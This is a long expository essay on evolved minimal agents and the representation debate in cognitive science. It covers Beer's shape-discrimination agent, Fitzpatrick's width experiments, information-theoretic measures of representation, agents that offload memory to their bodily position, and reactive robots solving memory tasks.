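Beer's agent moves from side to side beneath any falling object several times before settling underneath it if it is a circle, or off to one side if it is a diamond. The scoring did not require this movement, and nobody could have found it just by inspecting the equations. Zednik (2011) describes Beer's explanation of it in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*.

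Beer treated the agent's body and network as one system, coupled to its surroundings as another. The relative position of agent and object determines the sensory input, which affects the agent's velocity, and the velocity in turn changes the relative position. For each relative position, Beer held the input fixed and worked out the velocity at which the agent would settle. This gave him one map for circles and another for diamonds. In some regions of a map the settled velocity carries the agent towards the object, in others it carries the agent away, and in others either can happen. Where either can happen, the fixed input is the same in both cases, so only the network's earlier state can make the difference, and the agent's past therefore matters.

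During a trial the input keeps changing, so the agent's velocity lags behind the velocity it would settle at if the input were held fixed, much as the governor's arms lag behind the engine. Suppose the agent is moving towards the object when it enters a region where the settled velocity points away. It reverses if it stays there long enough for its velocity to change sign; otherwise it overshoots and keeps going. Neurons with longer time constants respond more slowly, so they produce more overshoots.

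The agent scans by repeatedly overshooting and reversing. The two maps differ enough that it ends up beneath a circle but to one side of a diamond. The maps also predict how altering the agent would change its behavior. If the alteration shrinks the central region, the agent avoids more objects, whether or not it should. If it enlarges that region at the expense of the surrounding areas of outward velocity, the agent catches more.

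Beer then examined the network's five interneurons. One plays no significant part. Each of the other four contributes its own pattern of pushes towards or away from the object, and the sum of these patterns is close to the agent's whole map for circles.

### No circle detector

In 1996 Beer asked whether his agents contained "circle detectors" and "diamond detectors", but his 2003 explanation needs neither. He concluded that, in a very real sense, the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", and that the distinction arises only over time, when the network is in its particular body and surroundings. The agent works without the kind of inner states he looked for, which would correspond fairly directly to the objects we would mention in describing the task.

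Two commentaries questioned how much this proves. In *Making Room for Representation*, Bullock (2003) argues that if a dynamical analysis could never reveal an internal representation, its failure to find one would be unsurprising. It would find none even in a program full of symbols. He adds that an agent's representations might correspond to features that matter to how it works but that we have no names for.

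Zednik's reading of Beer partly answers the first worry. Philosophers had often assumed that when two systems continuously shape each other, nobody can assign separate roles to their parts. Beer assigned such roles, first to the embodied network and its surroundings, then to single interneurons. Zednik concludes that one can search such an explanation for parts that produce representations and parts that use them. If so, coupling doesn't rule out representations, and their absence from Beer's agent is a finding about that agent. Bullock's second worry remains, because a search for familiar categories can miss unfamiliar ones.

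Andy Clark, who had posed the representation-hungry challenge with Toribio, raised a different doubt. Beer had found that the agent becomes irreversibly committed to catching or avoiding only shortly before it acts. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark imagines a child playing the same task as a video game. She may make a move, know at once that it is wrong, and be unable to stop. Her judgement can therefore differ from her action, which can't happen in Beer's agent because the same few neurons serve for both and its movements are the only evidence of a judgement.

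Clark admits that he may be changing the criterion, and he is, because the child's mistake does not bear on whether Beer's agent contains representations. But the child is wrong about the object rather than merely moving badly, and Beer's explanation has no way to describe that kind of error.

### Width

Fitzpatrick took up Beer's questions in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He evolved his own agents following Beer's 1996 design, with a population of 100 over several thousand generations, and ran experiments on one of them.

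He first changed the object's shape in mid-fall. The agent responded to the new shape only if the switch came early enough. After a later switch, it carried on as before, even though the object was in full view.

Next Fitzpatrick varied the objects' size. A circle with a diameter of 30 is 30 units wide, but a diamond with sides of 30 is 30√2, or about 42.4, units wide. The agent treated a circle 42.4 units wide as a diamond and a diamond 30 units wide as a circle. It approached anything between about 20 and 30 units wide and avoided everything else. Every agent he evolved for this task relied on width in some way. When he made the two shapes equally wide, he managed only a rather fragile solution.

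To find out how the agent measured width, Fitzpatrick made one ray at a time respond as if the object had the opposite shape. Only two rays mattered, and for an object that started on the right, they were the rightmost ray and the one just left of centre. A diamond activated both rays at the same time for a while, whereas with a circle one ray became inactive before the other became active. Fitzpatrick could shift the agent's behaviour anywhere between full attraction and full avoidance by artificially changing the length of this gap.

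In Fitzpatrick's agent, the outermost rays point 30 degrees from the vertical, so with even spacing the two critical rays are 40 degrees apart. Fifty units up, they are about 38 units apart, which is wider than a circle but narrower than a diamond, so only a diamond can touch both rays at once at that height. The measurement only works if the agent is under the object at roughly the right moment. Its movement towards the object gets it there in time, so telling the shapes apart depends partly on the timing of the approach.

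Fitzpatrick thought Beer's agent probably also used width. If it did, a "circle detector" would have been the wrong thing to look for. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo's later agent suggests that width isn't essential. Their circles were 30 units across and their lines 30 units long, so the two were equally wide if the lines stayed horizontal as they fell. Networks with only two spiking neurons between the sensory and motor neurons learned to tell them apart, but networks with one did not.

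### Three tests for an inner state

Fitzpatrick also asked whether anything in his agent was a representation. His evidence is easier to judge with three tests in hand, each stricter than the one before:

1. Decoding: an observer can work out some fact about the world from the inner state.
2. Use: the state affects behaviour because it carries that information.
3. Standing in: the state can go on doing this when the stimulus is no longer there.

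The tests of use and of standing in together cover most of Haugeland's first two conditions. None of the three covers his general scheme.

Decoding is a very easy test to pass. The activity of every interneuron in Fitzpatrick's agent correlated with the object's width, as expected when every sensor feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo measured how strongly each spiking neuron in their agents influenced the others, and found that the pattern differed between circles and lines. Agents with more distinct patterns tended to score better. But an agent that ends up under circles and far from lines gets different input in the two cases, and this alone will make its neurons behave differently. In Fitzpatrick's agent, the large differences in activity came late and resulted from whether the agent was near the object or far from it.

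Testing whether the agent uses this information requires interfering with its neurons. Fitzpatrick gave single interneurons a small "kick" at different moments while a diamond was falling. Kicking three of the five had little effect at any time. Kicking either of the other two, during a period that matched the one from the shape-switching experiment, made the agent act as if the diamond were a circle. Those two neurons clearly influence the outcome, but it is less clear that they do so because they carry information about width. A kick in the right direction might change the agent's response whatever the neuron's activity normally reflects. Setting the neurons to the exact values they have when a circle is falling would have been a better test. The experiments on the gap between the two rays come closer to showing that the agent uses information about width, but the information there is in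 the sensors.

The agent does not show that anything stands in for the object, because it can detect the object while shape matters. Afterwards it ignores shape, so something must preserve the outcome. Fitzpatrick's results suggest that the agent's position does this, rather than a neuron. If the agent is close to the object it stays close, and if it has moved away it stays away. Later kicks made no difference, which fits this reading, although a small kick might also fail to move a neuron out of a stable state. Most likely, the agent is offloading, in that it uses its position relative to the object to record what it has "decided".

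Fitzpatrick concluded that the agent contains no representation in the conventional sense, and that the critical moment is better described as a "bifurcation", the mathematical term for a point where a system's behaviour splits into different courses. He objects to calling the state a representation because it matters only briefly, and because a different pair of neurons does the same job when the object is on the other side. Neither objection seems decisive, since a representation could be short-lived or move about. He also asks what inside the agent would *use* the representation. Bechtel, who treats the steam valve as the user of the governor's arm angle, would presumably say the motor neurons. The better reason for Fitzpatrick's conclusion is that the object stays available for as long as its shape matters.

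### Are the inputs unruly?

Beer's task was meant to be harder than keeping a flywheel at constant speed, and the rays do deliver awkward data. Take the seven rays of the 2003 agent, which are 5 degrees apart, and suppose that they spread from a single point with the object's centre 150 units directly above it. A circle and a diamond then touch the same three rays and give these inputs:

| Object and height | Left ray | Central ray | Right ray |
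|---|---|---|---|
| Circle at 150 | 3.54 | 3.86 | 3.54 |
| Diamond at 150 | 3.56 | 4.15 | 3.56 |
| Circle at 100 | 6.03 | 6.14 | 6.03 |

At a height of 150, the circle produces sensor readings much closer to the diamond's than to its own readings 50 units lower. The agent has to respond alike to the circle at both heights, which requires compression, and differently to the diamond, which requires dilation. Movement helps with the dilation. If the agent shifts 5 units to one side while the object is at 150, the circle touches only two rays, but the diamond still touches three.

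The task technically meets the unruly-inputs criterion, but it is a mild case. There are only two kinds of object, both of fixed size, and one measurable property, width, separates them. By contrast, the list of things the Pope might own is endless. If the diamonds had come in many sizes, some narrower than the circles, width would have been useless and the task much more representation-hungry. Fitzpatrick considered using a range of sizes but did not have the computing power.

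Johnson and colleagues showed that the task needs little machinery. They wanted to test whether a body could do work usually credited to a nervous system, so they replaced the agent's interneurons and motor neurons with two identical networks of masses, springs and dampers. A weighted sum of the springs' lengths and speeds drove the motors. Five of their first 20 evolutionary runs succeeded, with 18 to 20 springs in each network, and the best controller scored 99.6 per cent.

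They then tested for memory by trying to recover earlier sensory input from the present state of the springs. Because successive inputs resemble each other, they counted only the information about earlier input that this resemblance couldn't explain. The best controller showed no convincing sign of memory, but another successful one, which moved away from the object and came back, showed some. They also cite 2006 work by Magg and Philippides in which a network with no dynamics of its own solved the same problem.

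Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, used this point to test Beer's conclusion. He defined representing as standing in, evolved agents for a simple categorisation task, and looked for inner states that met the definition. He found none in his first experiment. But agents with no internal state also did very well, so in his view the task was too easy for the result to be strong evidence. He then made the task more representation-hungry with a simple change. This time he found inner states that met the definition, and he concluded that the embodied and dynamical approach can accommodate representations.

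Mirolli's argument is sound about representations that stand in for something absent, because a task that a reactive controller can do does not require the agent to retain anything. It is less decisive about unruly inputs. Parity, for example, also requires no memory, but it does require recoding the present input, and a reactive controller may do a lot of recoding. The reactive agents show that Beer's task does not require an inner record of what the agent saw earlier. The agent's own movement can serve instead, since each step changes what it will detect next.

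### Measuring representation in bits

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, also made the task harder, and proposed a way to measure how much an agent represents. Their agent lives on a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join up. Blocks fall diagonally to the left or right, and the agent has to catch those two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide. It has four upward-facing sensors, with a gap of two squares in the middle, and each detects only whether something is above it. Of the eight patterns that can occur, just three identify the block's size, and no single pattern identifies its direction. The agent therefore has to compare readings from at least two moments, and Marstaller and colleagues report that the task can't be done without memory.

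Their measure, R, is the information that the agent's inner states share with the world beyond what its sensors already provide:

R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors, and M the state of the rest of the network, including its motor units. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone sees the result and 0 afterwards. The formula takes the uncertainty about E that remains when only S is known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when both S and M are known.

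Suppose a block is equally likely to be small or large. Half the time the sensors identify its size, and half the time they show nothing useful. Someone who knows only the sensors has on average 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the size. The value of R then depends on what the inner state holds:

| Inner state | Uncertainty that remains | R |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the sensors | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| Is right nine times in ten when the sensors are no help | 0.23 bits | 0.27 bits |
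| Always holds the correct size | 0 | 0.5 bits |

The copying agent is like a digital camera, the example Marstaller and colleagues use. A camera's inner states match the scene very well, but they contain only what just came in through the lens. The agent with perfect memory carries a full bit about the size, but its R is only half a bit because the sensors supply the other half.

For the real calculation they described the world in four bits: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. They evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensors, ten inner units and two motor units. One was an artificial neural network whose wiring could evolve. The other, which they call a Markov brain, consists of on-off units joined by logic gates. They ran 200 evolutions of each kind for 10,000 generations and tested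 the agents on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction.

Average R and average performance rose together in both kinds of network, and R rose further in the Markov brains. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains ended with perfect scores, while the best neural networks got 77 of the 80 cases right. In both kinds of network, the inner states came to share more information with the world of two steps earlier than with the present one. The Markov brains' movements at first became more predictable from the latest sensor readings, then less so, and they came to depend more on inner states.

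Marstaller and colleagues present representation as the expected consequence of adaptation, but their results support this only in part. Across the 200 final Markov brains, higher R tended to go with better performance (a rank correlation of 0.55), but across the neural networks there was no significant relation (−0.10). They also mention earlier neural networks with fixed wiring, in which performance improved while R stayed roughly constant. Evidently an agent can get better at a task without increasing R, at least up to a point.

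R is a careful version of the decoding test. Because it excludes information already in the sensors, it also tests for one mark of standing in, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the information. And even when R is high, the inner state may not carry the information by itself. Suppose a staircase lamp is controlled by two switches, where the top switch is the world, the lamp is the sensor, and the bottom switch is the inner state. If the switches are set independently and each is equally likely to be up or down, the bottom one gives no information about the top one. But the bottom switch and the lamp together determine the position of the top switch, so R is a full bit, even though nobody would say that one switch represents the other.

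The best evidence that the evolved agents pass the stricter tests comes from the wiring of one perfect Markov brain, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to a list of logical rules. Under one rule, unit 6 will be on at the next step if unit 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or unit 6 is on. So a detection by sensor 0 can switch on unit 6, which stays on after the detection ends until unit 4 switches it off. Under another rule, unit 15 comes on whenever sensor 0 is off and unit 6 is on. Unit 15 is one of the two motor units if the numbering runs from sensors to motors, as it seems to.

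Unit 6 is like the single neuron that stays changed by a past input, but here we can also see how the rest of the network uses that change. When sensor 0 is silent, a trace of its earlier signal still affects what the agent does, so the trace stands in, on a very small scale, for the earlier sensor reading. It could amount to something like "large block, moving left" only in combination with other units. Information about the four features of the world was mostly spread over several units in this way, and some units carried information about more than one feature. One latch is hardly a general scheme, so Haugeland's third condition remains open even though we know every rule the agent follows.

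### What an evolved agent can prove

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that researchers who want general principles should invent a whole simple creature, perhaps a "Martian three-wheeled iguana", instead of modelling one part of a real animal. Fitzpatrick defends Beer's method in this spirit. An evolved agent that does a task is an existence proof that the task can be done with that body, those sensors and that sort of network. If an analysis shows that nothing inside the agent stands in for the object, the task does not require an internal representation.

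Beer's agent and related agents show that sorting two shapes that remain in view doesn't require an inner symbol for each category. The result doesn't extend to tasks where the object is gone, such as the one a later agent faces when it compares two sizes. The Markov brains show that evolution can produce an agent that uses inner traces of earlier input when a task needs memory, but they don't show that such tasks always require internal representations.

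Neither result shows how any animal tells shapes apart by moving. Fitzpatrick's agent has no noise in its sensors, neurons or movements, and he warns that noise can change how such a system behaves. Even in simulation, success doesn't reveal the method, because spring-driven agents passed the same test in different ways. One crept towards the object in small steps, one found it quickly and hovered around it, and one scanned back and forth. To learn which of these an animal resembled, if any, a biologist would have to repeat Fitzpatrick's experiments on the animal, changing the object's shape in mid-fall, altering its width, and interfering with single neurons at chosen moments.

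## Comparing two sizes when the first object has gone

Beer's circle-catching agent can sense its object as long as the object's shape matters. In 2008 Paul Williams, Beer and Michael Gasser described agents evolved for a harder task, in which two objects of different sizes fall one after the other. The agent should catch the second object only when it is the smaller of the two, and should otherwise avoid it. This task meets the absence criterion directly, because the first object has gone when the second arrives and the agent has to act on a size it can no longer sense.

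The right response depends on the sizes of both objects. If the second object is 30 units wide, the agent should catch it if the first was 36 units wide and avoid it if the first was 24. An agent can still beat chance while ignoring the first object. If both sizes come evenly from the same range, an agent that catches every second object from the smaller half of the range and avoids the rest will be right three times in four. Success is good evidence of memory only if it is well above that level, or if the experimenter has chosen sizes for which this strategy does no better than chance.

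The agents resemble the one that tells circles from diamonds, and an evolved CTRNN again controls them. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, a talk on this work, Beer reports that both "largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies" evolved.

### Turning a size into a position

*Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (Candadai, 2021) describes the embodied strategy, in which some agents moved away from the first object until their position carried nearly perfect information about its size. The task requires memory, but Candadai finds no explicit storage mechanism inside these agents and says they offloaded the memory to their position.

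An agent much simpler than an evolved one shows how position can record the first object's size. Suppose that both objects are round and fall down the same vertical line, and that the agent has a single ray pointing straight up. The agent starts on the line, under the first object, and moves right until the ray no longer touches the object, then stops. If the object is 28 units wide, its edge is 14 units from the line, so the agent stops 14 units out. With a wider object, it would stop further out.

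The first object lands and disappears, but the agent stays where it is. When the second object falls, it touches the ray only if it is larger than the first, because only then does it reach further out. The table shows what happens when the second object is always 30 units wide, with its edge 15 units from the line.

| Width of first object | Agent's distance from the line | Does the second object touch the ray? | Correct response |
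|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | Yes | Avoid |
| 28 | 14 | Yes | Avoid |
| 32 | 16 | No | Catch |
| 36 | 18 | No | Catch |

The agent has reduced the comparison between a present object and an absent one to whether anything is touching the ray now. Identical second objects call for different responses depending on the size of the first, which is dilation in Clark and Toribio's sense. A network that received identical inputs would have to supply the difference itself, but the agent makes the inputs different by standing in different places.

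The simplified agent does need a little memory of another kind. It should stop when it loses contact with the first object but move back underneath when it has no contact with the second, so it must keep track of which object is falling. It must also stick to its choice, because a smaller object will touch the ray as the agent moves back in. Two units that switch on and stay on, like the self-exciting unit in the account of CTRNNs, would be enough, and neither would store an object's size.

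### Where the size is at each moment

To trace the size through a trial, Beer and Williams used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X)

Here S is the size of the first object, X is whatever the researcher is examining, such as one neuron's activity or the agent's position, and H is uncertainty in bits, as in the measure R. If the first object is equally likely to have any of eight sizes, the uncertainty about its size is 3 bits. If the agent takes a different position for each size, its position carries all 3 bits. If it takes only four positions, one for each pair of neighbouring sizes, its position carries 2 bits.

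When an agent offloads the first object's size to its own position, that information has to pass through the network first. The agent moves only when its motor neurons drive it, so if their activity did not vary with the object's size, it would end up in the same place for every object. Once the agent has stopped, its position alone can preserve the size. When the second object comes into range, the sensor readings depend on a combination of the two sizes. In the simplified agent, contact with the ray shows which object is larger, but the network never recovers the size of the first.

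This is possible because the agent can move while the first object is present. In the contrasting condition, the agent had to watch the first object without moving, so its position was the same whatever the object's size, and the size information stayed in neural activity. In their 2015 analysis, Beer and Williams traced this information through each internal neuron to find which ones still carried it at the end of the first stage. They also measured how much each neuron's activity during the second stage revealed about *relative* size, or whether the second object was larger or smaller than the first.

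The same two researchers also analysed the agent as a dynamical system, using Beer's earlier method of holding the input fixed to see where the network would settle. Early in the second object's fall there was one attractor, and the network was heading towards it in every trial. Later there were two, one associated with catching and the other with avoiding. By then the network's state depended on the two sizes, and the trials split into two groups heading for different attractors.

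One neuron carried the most information about relative size when the catching and avoiding trials were furthest apart in state space, so the two analyses agree about timing. But a path through state space shows how each state led to the next in a single trial, while mutual information is calculated over a whole set of trials. If the experimenter used only 30-unit first objects, there would be no uncertainty about the first object's size, so no neuron would carry information about it. Yet in each trial the neurons would go through exactly the same changes as before.

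Tracing information is a form of decoding, the easiest of the three tests applied to the circle-catching agent. The dynamical analysis adds evidence that the agent uses the information, because it shows how differences in the network's state lead to different actions.

### The same task without a body

Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, gave the comparison task to networks that had no body. A network received a number for the first size until time 5, nothing from time 5 to time 15, and then a number for the second size. It had to output +1 if the second was larger and −1 if it was smaller. All 100 evolutionary runs produced a network that could do the task. The best network classified every pair correctly, and scored 93.12 per cent only because its outputs were slightly off the target values.

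The network had no body to move, so it could preserve the first object's size only in its own activity. At first, only the input carried information about the size. As the network's activity came to reflect the size, both carried it, and during the gap only the network did.

When the second number arrived, the input again carried information about the first, because the second size was always exactly one unit above or below the first. If the second size is 5, the first was 4 or 6. This removes the three-in-four shortcut, since a middling second size is equally likely to be the larger or the smaller of the pair. The input narrows the first size to two values, but the task depends on which of the two it was, and that information can come only from the network's earlier activity.

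Neural activity in this network, and in the agent that had to keep still, seems to meet Haugeland's conditions. The first size is absent, and the activity guides behaviour in its place. The activity also varies with the size over a range, so it belongs to a scheme with many possible stand-ins, though the scheme is very narrow. The governor's arm angle also varied over a range, but the speed it tracked was never absent.

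### Does moving make a comparison easier?

Agents that can move do not always evolve a way to use that ability. Rohde (2010), in *Multisensory Perceptual Discrimination in Evolved Networks and Agents*, evolved controllers to judge which of two objects was larger. Both objects stayed present throughout, so this was not a memory task in the sense that Williams, Beer and Gasser's was. In one version, a CTRNN received the two sizes directly. In the other, a CTRNN controlled an agent that had four rays and had to move from side to side to see both objects.

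Rohde ran evolution 20 times for each version. Seven of the networks that received the sizes directly performed well enough to analyse. Another seven used only one object's size and classified it as "big or not". None of the 20 moving agents could reliably tell the larger object from the smaller across the whole range. Most of them also attended to only one object, even though Rohde rewarded them slightly for looking at both. Giving the agents a sensor for their own position did not help.

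The moving agents had a harder perceptual problem than the networks, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of movement. The agents had to work out each size from distances along their rays, while the networks received it as a number. Moving also created a need for memory, since an agent that looks at the objects in turn has to combine two views. Still, the agents did use movement. One steered towards the smaller object under some circumstances and then based its judgement on the activity that was driving it there. This helped it decide, but Rohde's agents did not develop anything like a position that reliably recorded one object's size for comparison with the other.

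### Running blind to a remembered place

In 1999, Beer and Gallagher had already tried to evolve memory for an absent object, citing Clark's idea of representation-hungry tasks as a reason. *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* describes an agent that must catch a falling square. The agent can watch the square with its 15 sensors while it stays nearly still, but once the agent exceeds a very low speed, all its sensors switch off for the rest of the trial. It must then move the right distance and stop without seeing where it is going.

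Two of three evolutionary runs produced agents that did this fairly well. On 2,000 random trials, their average squared errors were about 139 and 238, or typical misses of about 12 and 15 units. The squares were 10 units wide and fell up to 110 units to one side during evolution. Both agents waited, watched, and then made a single movement that slowed to a stop near the right place. The less accurate one seemed to have memorised a few stopping places and could not aim for points between them. The other could reach most positions in its range, with larger errors near the centre and the edges.

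Gallagher and Beer did not analyse how these agents kept track of the location, but they asked whether it was represented in one neuron, in a group of neurons, or not at all. Part of the answer follows from the set-up. Once the sensors are off, the input term in the CTRNN equation is zero, so the network's state at that moment determines everything it does afterwards, including how far the agent travels. If two squares require movements of different lengths, the network must be in a different state for each when the sensors turn off. The agent's position cannot account for the difference, because it is the same at the start of every trial and the agent cannot sense it while moving.

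The agent passes the tests of use and standing in, whichever neurons are responsible. For the agent that could aim across most of its range, it seems reasonable to say that the state represents where the square is relative to the starting point. The agent sets this state by watching the square, and evolution favoured settings that brought it to the right place. One could object that the state stands for a distance to travel, not for the square, much as the tension in a catapult fixes where a stone will land without standing for the target. But a catapult doesn't set its own tension by watching the target, and calling the agent's state a command to move a certain distance would describe the same state by its effect.

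### Is the position itself a representation?

The agents that used their position pose a different problem. After the first object has gone and before the second appears, the simplified agent's position guides its behaviour in place of the absent size, and each size has a different position. The position therefore meets Haugeland's three conditions for being a representation. A defender of representations can say that offloading has moved the representation out of the network but has not eliminated it.

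Someone who wants to compare two bolts in different rooms can close a pair of calipers on the first bolt, lock the jaws, and see whether the second bolt fits through the gap. They don't have to remember the width, but only because the calipers preserve it.

An anti-representationalist could reply that nothing in the agent reads its position. The simplified agent has no sensor for it, and the network responds only to contact with the second object, which is present. On this view, the position only affects what the agent senses, as a person's height affects whether they can see over a wall. The first object put the agent there, but many events have lasting effects that don't represent anything.

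This reply has some force against the claim that the agent consults a record, but it does less to show that the agent's position doesn't stand in for the size. Suppose the first object was 28 units wide, so the agent stopped 14 units out, and an experimenter pushes the agent 4 units further during the gap. When a 30-unit object then falls, it won't touch the ray, and the agent will try to catch it, as it would if the first object had been 36 units wide. The agent's position now misrepresents the first object's size, which a mere lasting effect could not do.

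The agent's position can misrepresent the first object's size because the position has a function. Evolution favoured agents whose movements led to correct comparisons, and moving away from the first object helped only because the stopping place varied with the object's size. On an account like Millikan's, which Bechtel used to argue that the governor contains representations, this history is enough for the position to represent the size. The network's response to the ray meets Bechtel's requirement that something use the representation, although the network uses the position only through its effect on the next input.

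An anti-representationalist might reject the line between agent and surroundings. Beer argues in the abstract of another talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, that the proper unit of analysis is "an entire brain-body-environment system". Some philosophers object to drawing the boundary of cognition so widely, because being coupled to a cognitive system does not make something part of it. Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) respond in *The Dynamically Extended Mind* with a simulation of two agents that interact through sound, in which the interaction as a whole has properties that cannot be reduced to what each agent contributes in isolation.

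But a wider boundary would not remove the representation. If the cognitive system includes the body and its surroundings, the agent's position is a state inside that system, and by Haugeland's conditions it is an internal representation. If the system is only the network, the position is outside it, and the agent relies on an external representation. To avoid both conclusions, an anti-representationalist has to argue that the position doesn't represent the size.

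The distinction between internal and external is still worth keeping. Clark and Toribio expected an inner state to replace whatever is absent, and the offloading agents show that this doesn't have to happen. Clark could easily accept this result, since he and the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory.

The location of the stand-in also affects what a researcher will find. Marstaller and colleagues count only a network's own units as inner states when they calculate R. If the network had settled into the same state after every first object, its R for the object's size would be zero during the gap, even though the agent went on to compare the sizes correctly. Counting the agent's position as an inner state would raise R to the full uncertainty about the size.

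In *Cognitive Distinctions as a Language for Cognitive Science*, Gaul and Izquierdo argue against inferring an ability from success alone, since a colour-blind friend who fetches the red pen from another room may have read the label. They propose describing an agent by the distinctions it makes in each of its internal states. A state distinguishes two stimuli if they lead to sufficiently different behaviour when the agent starts in that state. This approach separates the two strategies in the comparison task well. In the agent that kept still, the network's state after a 24-unit object has to distinguish second objects smaller than 24 units from larger ones, and after a 36-unit object the threshold has to be 36 units. A network that offloads the first size to the body can make the same distinction every time, such as contact or no contact, because the body has already adjusted for that size.

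### What might remain in the neurons

The agent's position carries nearly perfect information about the first object's size, but its neurons could carry the same information. Their activity reflected the size while the agent was moving away, and traces of that activity could remain while the second object fell.

How long traces of the first object's size last depends on the neurons. Without input or connections, a unit's state decays to under 1 per cent of its starting value after five time constants, so a long gap between the objects would erase the traces in fast units. Slow units would keep them longer. A network with several attractors could keep them indefinitely, because different sizes might leave it in different attractors.

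An experimenter could find out whether the agent relies on its position or its neurons to carry the first object's size by interfering during the gap. The experimenter could move the agent to the position it takes up after a different first object, leaving its neurons alone, or leave it in place and set its neurons to the values they have after a different first object. If only the first change alters the agent's choice, the agent relies on its position and doesn't use any size information left in its neurons. If both changes do, the agent uses both, and "offloading" would describe only part of how it remembers the size.

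Whatever the result, the first object's size has to be stored somewhere in the agent or its surroundings. An agent that can move could evolve to store it in more places, including its own position, but this depends on the surroundings staying the same. If the second object fell at an unpredictable distance from the first, the agent's position relative to the first would be of little use. The macaques have this problem because a macaque may be anywhere when it meets a rival it saw grooming a high-ranking female the day before, so it can't use its position to determine whether to back off.

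## Robots that handle memory tasks with no internal state

The agents that compared two sizes had neurons that could have stored the first size, even when their position carried that information. Some researchers have ruled out storage in neurons by using a reactive controller, whose output depends only on its present input. Such a controller keeps no internal state from one moment to the next, so it seems unable to remember anything.

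This reasoning is correct for a controller with no body. Suppose an experimenter shows a network a red or a green light, then darkness, then a signal to respond. When the signal comes, a reactive network has the same input whichever light was shown, so its response can't depend on the colour.

A robot is different because its actions change what it senses next. *Higher coordination with less control* (2009) describes this loop formally, using "world" for the robot's body and its surroundings together. If we leave chance aside, the loop for a reactive controller is

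Sₜ = g(Wₜ), Aₜ = f(Sₜ), Wₜ₊₁ = h(Wₜ, Aₜ)

where W is the state of the world, S the sensor input and A the action. Substituting one equation into the next gives

Aₜ₊₁ = f(g(h(Wₜ, Aₜ)))

Each action can therefore depend on the one before it, and through that on earlier ones, although f has no memory. But an early event can affect a late action only if it leaves a lasting difference in the world and the sensors register that difference when the robot has to act.

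### Inverted vision

In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) gave a simulated agent with a reactive controller two tasks that seem to need internal states. One was to orient itself by sight despite inverted sensory input, and the other was to tell objects apart.

Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo explained how the agent succeeds with inverted vision without appealing to a stored record. A single reading doesn't show whether vision is normal or inverted, so the agent would apparently have to make a trial movement, see whether the object moved towards the centre of its view, and remember the result. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo studied how the controller responded at each instant and how those responses played out over time. They concluded that the agent's recent history of interaction with its surroundings helps produce its behaviour.

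An imaginary agent, simpler than theirs, shows how this can work. It moves left and right beneath a falling object that starts somewhere in its view, and it follows four rules:

- If the object is far away, move left.
- If nothing is in view, move right.
- If the object is close but off-centre, move right.
- If the object is close and central, stop.

While the object is high, the agent moves left until it loses sight of the object, then right until it sees the object again, so it stays to the object's left. Once the object gets close, the agent moves right until it is underneath. None of the rules depends on which side the object appears, so inverting the agent's vision doesn't change its behavior. The final move to the right is correct only because the earlier moves put the agent on the object's left. If someone moved the agent to the object's right just before the object came close, it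 would go the wrong way.

### Walls and cylinders

Nolfi's *Power and limits of reactive agents* (2002) attributes the success of reactive agents to their ability to coordinate perception and action. An agent's movements partly determine which sensory patterns it will receive.

One of his examples is a small wheeled robot that has to find a cylinder in a walled arena and stay beside it. Its infrared sensors respond to nearby surfaces, and many readings beside a wall are almost the same as readings beside the cylinder, so a rule that classified one reading at a time would often be wrong. The evolved robots don't use such a rule. Their responses carry them away from walls but produce small back-and-forth movements that keep them beside the cylinder, which makes that position an attractor.

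A robot with no internal state can behave differently at a wall and a cylinder because the wall is wider. The robot could shift right whenever something is straight ahead, and shift left when it senses something only to its left. At a wall, something is always straight ahead, so the robot keeps shifting right until it reaches a corner. At a cylinder, it shifts right until the cylinder is to its left, then shifts back, and so stays near the cylinder. The robot responds to an object straight ahead in the same way in both cases, and its behavior differs only because the readings that follow differ.

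Clark and Toribio expected an agent to handle unruly inputs by mapping them to one inner state. This robot's movements instead bring it to one place, and the task only requires it to stay there. If the robot later had to do something elsewhere that depended on what it had found, its position beside the cylinder would no longer help.

Nolfi also describes agents that fall between purely reactive and purely representational ones. Their internal state reflects their recent actions and so can indirectly carry information about their surroundings. For example, a robot that has followed a wall for a long time without turning must be beside one of the longer walls.

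### A cue in a corridor

The cylinder and the falling object are both still present when the agent has to respond to them. The usual test for memory over a delay is the T-maze. A robot starts at the foot of the T, passes a cue on one side of the corridor, and must turn to that side at the junction, where it can no longer sense the cue.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, point out that a reactive robot can solve the simple T-maze by moving towards the cue and then following the nearby wall. Suppose the corridor is 60 centimetres wide and the robot follows three rules:

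| Where the robot is | Input after a left cue | Input after a right cue | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the cue | Cue on the left | Cue on the right | Steer towards the cue |
| Further along | Left wall at 10 cm, right wall at 50 cm | Left wall at 50 cm, right wall at 10 cm | Keep the nearer wall at 10 cm |
| At the junction | Wall ahead, left wall nearer | Wall ahead, right wall nearer | Turn towards the nearer side wall |

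When the robot reaches the junction, the cue has long been out of range. But the robot is near the left wall only because the cue was on the left, so contact with that wall can trigger the left turn.

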